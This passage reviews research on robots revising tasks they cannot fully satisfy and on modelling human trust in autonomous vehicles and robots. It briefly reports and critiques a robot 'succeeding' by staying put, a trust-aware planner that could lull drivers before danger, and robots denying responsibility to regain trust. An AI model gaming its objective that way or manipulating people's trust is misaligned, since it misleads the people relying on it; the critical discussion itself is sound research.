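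Building the two products took 13.0 and 21.3 seconds on a laptop, and the model checker PRISM computed each curve and each policy in less than 2 seconds. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska also ran 1,000 simulations, which matched the calculated probabilities to within 2 percent. This is good evidence that the calculations are right, although the simulations used the same model of the robot's movement and so did not test that model.

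Larger problems could be much harder. The products had 3,257 and 3,930 state-action pairs, compared with about 500 in the original MDP. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska note that the construction grows exponentially with the number of allowed substitutions. In the worst case, any label can replace any other and every action can lead to every state. Each action then has |Σ|^|Q| copies, where |Σ| is the number of possible labels and |Q| is the number of states. The grid robot avoided this because each move had only a few possible outcomes.

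The number of choices grows because the policy must choose a reading for every possible outcome before the robot moves. A designer could instead add an intermediate state after each move, where the policy chooses a reading once the outcome is known. This would give the same trade-offs, and the number of choices would grow only in proportion to the number of readings.

### Success by staying put

In the three-region task, the robot reaches a success probability of 1 without visiting any of the regions. It stays where it started and counts the floor there as each region in turn. This is mathematically correct, since the user allowed all three substitutions, but few people would call it success. The reported cost of 5.7 is also slightly puzzling, because the three substitutions add up to 6, and Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska do not explain the difference.

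The curve gives the probability of completing some allowed revision of the task, which means little without a description of the revision. Adding the probability of completing the original task would help, but not enough, because it is 0 both for the robot that stays put and for the one that delivers the dishes through the bedroom. Most owners would see a large difference between those two outcomes.

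The user therefore has to express nearly all of their values through the costs. The bedroom route is preferable because the user gave it a cost of 1 and gave failing to deliver the dishes a cost of 10. If a baby were asleep in the bedroom, the parents might want to reverse those numbers, and the lowest-cost way to reach probability 1 would then be to leave the dishes in the common room. If the parents forgot to reverse them, the method could not detect the mistake.

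Even careful users could find the costs hard to set, because the cost of a substitution is added at every step. Crossing a bedroom that covers five grid cells has five times the cost of crossing one that covers a single cell, so a finer grid raises the cost of the same route. The 2015 method avoided this by recording a label only when it changed. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska did not test whether users can choose sensible costs or understand a Pareto curve.

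### Other methods for tasks that cannot be fully satisfied

In *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014), Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan look for the achievable specification closest to the user's. They want a robot that cannot do a task to explain why and propose similar tasks that it can do. In one of their examples, a robot needs so much room to manoeuvre that its task is impossible, although the user's map suggests otherwise. They proved that finding the closest specification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their faster approximate algorithm usually found the best answer in tests. Their method assumes that the robot moves predictably. Its advantage is that it produces a revised specification that the user can inspect, whereas Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's method produces a policy and two numbers.

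Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, do allow for chance. In their example, a robot has to check every office in a building, but some doors may be closed. Their method first maximises the probability of completing the whole task, then maximises the progress made if completion becomes impossible, and finally minimises time or another cumulative cost. The method is easier to use because users don't have to set substitution costs. Its priority order works well for offices, since checking nine out of ten is better than checking none. It works less well for the dishes, because the direct route is the only way to complete the task as written. The robot would therefore take that route and break the dishes 40 percent of the time.

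Other researchers have dealt with tasks that never end, which co-safe logic excludes. When a robot has no chance of satisfying such a task, the method in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (Guo and Zavlanos, 2017) minimises how often the robot enters a bad state. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that must keep visiting two bases, one of which may be surrounded by obstacles. Its method optimises the probability of success, the degree of violation and the running cost together.

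### Work from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent method comes from Kamale, Yu and Vasile's *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025). Users set penalties for substitutions, as in the 2016 method, but also for dropping part of a task. For example, a shopper might accept bread from a local bakery instead of the supermarket at a penalty of 5, or go without ice cream at a penalty of 12. Kamale and colleagues tested the method on a New York City road network with 378,040 nodes. For the most complex task with substitutions, it cut the search time from 49 minutes to less than 5, but the resulting plan was 21 percent worse than the best one. The method assumes that the robot always moves as intended, so it doesn't address tasks that are possible but unlikely to succeed.

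Several groups have tried to make costs easier to set. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer preferences from comparisons between pairs of outcomes. Users can also say that two outcomes are not comparable, which numerical costs do not allow. This is easier for the user but harder for the computer, since deciding whether a model of a given size fits the answers is NP-complete. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) describes a way to learn the weights in a temporal-logic task from human preferences, but an expert still has to write the formulas.

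Watanabe and colleagues learn the task itself from demonstrations, along with the demonstrator's preferences. They build safety rules into the learning so that the learned task never includes unsafe behaviour. The robot weighs those preferences against the resources it uses, but it always completes the learned task. Amorese and Lahijanian had earlier computed similar trade-offs for robots with several tasks in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks* (2023).

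A person's preferences are also an incomplete guide when a robot's choices affect other people. In *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, Wu and Lyu (2026) simulated a car with an ambulance close behind it and a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front. Hard braking caused a collision with the ambulance, and relaxing the rules as little as possible nearly made the car hit the pedestrian. Their method, which compares the risks to each of the other road users, steered the car out of its lane and past the pedestrian. The method is far too slow for real driving, because approximating one Pareto curve in a highway scenario took up to 44.8 seconds, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds.

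A robot can also learn new skills instead of having its task changed. *INPROVF* (2025) uses a language model to propose new skills when a robot's assumptions about its surroundings have failed, then formally checks that those skills solve the problem. The dish-carrying robot, for example, might learn to push the object away from the kitchen entrance.

### Showing the user the trade-off

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's paper on revising tasks never mentions trust, although it credits the same mobile autonomy programme that supported their work on trust. The paper could still be connected to trust, though this is an interpretation, because a robot could show its owner the trade-off before departing from an instruction. The owner would learn that the direct route has a 40 percent chance of breaking the dishes and could then decide whether to allow the bedroom route.

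This could correct an owner's overestimate of the robot's ability, which is a matter of competence trust. It would also keep the robot from entering a forbidden room without permission, which might make the owner doubt that it follows instructions at all. The owner would need a plain description of what the robot will do at each point on the curve, because a success probability of 1 can mean that the dishes never leave the common room.

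The figures would also have to be accurate. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that when a robot translates spoken or written instructions into temporal logic, any guarantee depends on the translation, on matching the words to the right objects and places, and on the model of the robot's actions. If the real robot drops the tray more often than its model predicts, showing the owner a success probability of 0.6 would encourage overtrust.

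## What studies with people show about modelling trust

Huang and his co-authors did not test their trust logic, PRTL*, on people. Experiments by other researchers show how well a model of trust can predict when people will rely on a machine.

In *Cognitive Trust in Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2021), Lu Feng asked nearly the same questions as Lahijanian had in 2017, and her group at the University of Virginia studied them using a driving simulator.

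### Planning a route around the driver's trust

In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) considered a self-driving car that may meet a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The driver can take over each time. The car cannot observe the driver's trust, so they used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the system estimates a hidden part of the state from evidence. The hidden part here is trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

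To learn how trust changes, they showed driving videos to 100 people online. Each participant went through nine incidents, chose whether to take over, watched the result and then answered four questions about trust. The researchers fitted this rule to the answers:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random error

The values of α and β depend on the type of incident and on whether the participant took over. Trust tended to rise when participants left the car in control, and to stay the same or fall when they took over.

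Sheng and colleagues also compared two models of the decision to take over. In one, drivers had a fixed belief in the car's ability to handle each type of incident, while in the other that belief depended on trust. The model with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −359 against −447 (closer to zero is better). If these totals cover all 900 decisions, the typical probability that the model assigned to a participant's actual choice rose from about 0.61 to 0.67. The improvement is modest, and the researchers measured it on the same data they used to fit the models.

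The planner then looked for the route with the highest expected reward. When the car handled an incident by itself, it earned 3 points for a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle and 1 for a truck. It earned 5 for an empty road, and nothing when the driver took over. The planner that modelled trust chose a route with the truck first and the pedestrian last. The comparison route had the same incidents, but with the pedestrian first and the truck last. If trust never changed, the two routes would have the same expected reward, so the experiment in effect tested whether the order of events matters.

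Of 22 people in the simulator, the 11 on the trust-based route earned significantly higher rewards (at the 1 percent level) and took over from the car less often than the 11 on the other route. This is good evidence that early events affect how people treat a car later in the same trip.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about safety. The simulated car could handle every incident, so relying on it was always right and the experiment could not detect overtrust. Ethics rules also kept crashes and near-crashes out of the online videos, so the model had no data on how trust falls after a failure. On a real road, building up a driver's trust with easy incidents before the most dangerous one could make the driver less ready to intervene, and a planner that rewards reliance would score this as a success.

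Sheng and colleagues also used PRISM to compute Pareto curves, which showed, for example, how much extra distance a driver would have to accept for higher trust on arrival. They acknowledge that they fitted one model to everyone, although trust may change differently from person to person.

### Kwiatkowska's return to trust

Kwiatkowska later worked with Feng's group on a method that makes trust part of the robot's task. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2019 paper on PRTL* but uses a POMDP with the trust model from the online study. Its specifications can set conditions on the probabilities that the car assigns to different levels of trust. In one example, the car must visit three intersections in order without the driver's trust dropping below 2, and on arrival the probability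 that trust is at least 6 must be at least 0.5.

The published formula is weaker than this description. Its structure is:

¬lowtrust U (◇ tour)

◇ means "eventually", and "tour" is short for visiting the intersections and arriving with high trust. Under the usual meaning of "until", trust has to stay above the minimum only until "the car will eventually complete the tour" becomes true. That statement is already true at the start of any run that completes the tour, so the formula never enforces the minimum. A chain of "until" conditions, one for each intersection, would enforce it.

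In the simulator, 21 people each took four drives, one on a trust-aware route and one on a shortest route for each of two tasks. The predicted probabilities that the trust-aware routes would meet the specifications were 0.84 and 0.73. The routes met them for 18 and 17 of the 21 participants, or 0.86 and 0.81. The trust-aware routes had a small advantage over the shortest routes, with a success rate of 85 percent against 77.5 percent and average trust of 4.60 against 4.39. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. The 85 percent also does not match the 35 successes in 42 trust-aware drives, which make 83 percent.

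They observed that drivers did not always trust the car more after watching it handle the same incident several times, and that trust was hard to rebuild after it had stayed low for a long time. The rule with α and β cannot represent the second pattern because it uses only the current level of trust, not how long trust has been at that level. Yu (2025) again covered trust-based models in a seminar talk, *Formal Verification for Trustworthy Human-Robot Collaboration*.

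### When reported trust and behaviour come apart

Both driving studies represent trust as a single number. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested whether one number is enough to predict what people do.

The researchers recruited 400 people for an online game with a drone that searched for targets, mapped terrain and fought fires. In each round, participants could let the drone choose where to go or spend points to control it themselves. They told half the participants that they were playing with a robot and the other half that another person was steering the drone, but the same software made the choices for both groups. The software had four versions, which combined high or low ability with high or low risk-taking. Participants saw the results only in the search task, so the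 other tasks tested how they applied what they had learned.

People noticed differences in both the drones' ability and their appetite for risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the more capable drones' ability at 0.52 and the less capable drones' at 0.29. They rated the bolder drones' appetite for risk at 0.66 and the cautious drones' at 0.42. Both ratings helped to predict how much trust people reported.

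Reported trust alone poorly predicted whether participants in the robot group would delegate. A model that also included perceived ability, perceived intention and the participant's own preference fitted much better, by 82 points on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra variables. A difference of 10 is usually considered large. Perceived intention mattered mainly through its match with the participant's preference. Cautious people were less likely to delegate if they believed the drone was risk-seeking (coefficient −1.80), while risk-seeking people were more likely to (−1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19).

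Participants who thought they had a human partner reported significantly more trust, but they did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32). A designer therefore cannot assume that higher trust ratings will lead to more reliance, although the result does not prove that the two groups behaved identically.

These results count against a theory that gives trust as one number per task, at least when the task is described as loosely as "search for targets". PRTL* can account for them better because it separates competence trust from disposition trust. A modeller could also write the person's preference into the task, such as "find targets without choosing the riskier location", so that the trust value reflects the match, but would have to know that preference beforehand. The study tests disposition trust only indirectly, since appetite for risk differs from willingness to do a job.

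The study offers some support for modelling people's beliefs about a machine instead of only measuring their reliance on it. Searching and mapping required the same ability, and ratings of ability changed less between them (0.14) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17). Searching and fire-fighting both involved a choice about risk, and ratings of risk appetite changed less between them (0.16) than between searching and mapping (0.22). The differences are small but significant, and they suggest that people carry over the belief relevant to the new task.

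### How trust breaks and recovers

Beliefs about ability and intention also change separately after something goes wrong. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent 44 students on two simulated military missions behind a guide who could detect explosives. Half had a robot as their guide and half a human soldier. On each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission the guide later explained that its sensor had been too weak, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Participants rated the guide from 1 to 5:

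| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of ability ended at nearly the same level in both cases, while ratings of benevolence ended more than a point lower after the choice. The pattern was the same for human and robot guides. This fits a theory that separates competence from disposition. The rise in ability ratings after the guide admitted that its sensor was too weak is harder to explain. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission worked as an apology, and that some participants blamed the sensor rather than the guide. A model that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule could account for the rise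 only if it represented the guide and its sensor separately, or if participants had feared something worse.

An explanation can also take time to restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined a call for help because it was helping someone else leave the building. Half of the players read only that the robot was busy, and the other half read the reason. Without the reason, trust on a 10-point scale fell from 8.11 to 4.26, then recovered to 6.21 by the end of the game. With the reason, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74, then recovered to 7.89.

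A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, produced a different result. Scores fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the groups differed. Anyone building a model of trust would have to decide which of these measures it should predict.

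Other results do not fit the idea that success builds trust and failure reduces it. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a period without errors and rose after a failure. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, two studies with an industrial robot found that trust fell after a failure and then recovered, as expected, but found no statistically significant rise in trust before the failure.

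Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, measured reliance by having 16 participants choose, in 60 trials each, whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine alone or to steer it themselves. They modelled trust as a hidden state, either high or low. For simple deliveries, people with high trust always sent the robot alone, and people with low trust did so about half the time. When the robot denied responsibility for a failure, people with high trust kept it with probability 0.88, compared with 0.74 when the robot gave a detailed explanation. A detailed explanation was the best way to raise low trust, but it worked with a probability of only 0.1.

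Restoring trust was not necessarily good for the participants. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100 and steering by hand earned 30. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, so sending it alone was worth

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5

points on average. Participants with high trust were therefore relying on the robot too much by the game's own scoring, unless they put a high value on the effort they saved. Mangalindan and colleagues warn designers against dishonest denials. In this game, though, even an honest message that restored trust would have lowered the average score.

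### Whether users need to understand the proofs

Salehi Fathabadi, who had earlier worked on verifying trust with Event-B at the University of Southampton, raises a different objection to the formal approach in *The Trust-Safety Divide* (2025). She argues that proofs of safety do not create trust, because almost nobody except specialists can understand them. For example, engineers might prove that a train control system never causes a collision under specified conditions, but operators who cannot see why it makes its decisions may still override it and make the railway less safe. She wants researchers to verify properties linked to trust as well as safety, such as whether a robot is predictable, and to translate proofs automatically into evidence that users can understand.

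The objection is plausible, but her evidence is thin. She cites surveys in which only 44 percent of people were comfortable with businesses using AI and 91 percent of organisations doubted they were ready to use it safely. Neither figure concerns robots with proofs of safety, and she reports no experiment of her own.

A proof can justify reliance even if the user never reads it. Airline passengers, for example, depend on engineers and regulators to study the evidence that their plane is safe. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes similar certification for machine learning, in which an independent third party confirms that a product meets the requirements. The paper favours the word "reliance" over "trust" for technical products, but notes that certification itself depends on trust in the auditors' competence.

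Kwiatkowska's later statements support this reply. In a lecture at FedCSIS (2023), a computer science conference, she described trust as a willingness to depend on another party and be vulnerable to its actions. This description is closer to the definition by Mayer and his colleagues than to the subjective evaluation in PRTL*. She said that sound engineering, including standards and safety assurance, increases trust, and called for accountability and appropriate regulation. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) also assume that AI safety assurance requires regulated processes and someone who is accountable.

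Salehi Fathabadi notes that regulatory inspectors struggle with the output of proof software too. Training inspectors is much easier than teaching logic to every passenger, but inspectors would have to check that the formula matches its English description as well as checking the proof. The formula by Yu and colleagues left out a minimum level of trust that their English description included, and an inspector who checked only the calculation would have missed the omission.

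The reply also makes trust in institutions more important, and researchers know little about how such trust affects people's use of robots. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, found that research on social robots almost entirely ignores it. They also doubt that people can trust a robot in the full sense, because a robot can disappoint them but not betray them. Yet the students in the military experiment judged a robot that had knowingly put them at risk as harshly as a human who had done the same.

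Users would still need a certified system explained to them, because a certificate covers only certain conditions and a driver has to know when the car is outside them. In a later seminar talk, *Towards Assured Reliable and Interactive Autonomy*, Lahijanian (2021) discussed why explanations matter when machines make decisions. He presented a way to produce easily interpreted, verifiable explanations of plans for several agents, although he did not describe this work as research on trust.
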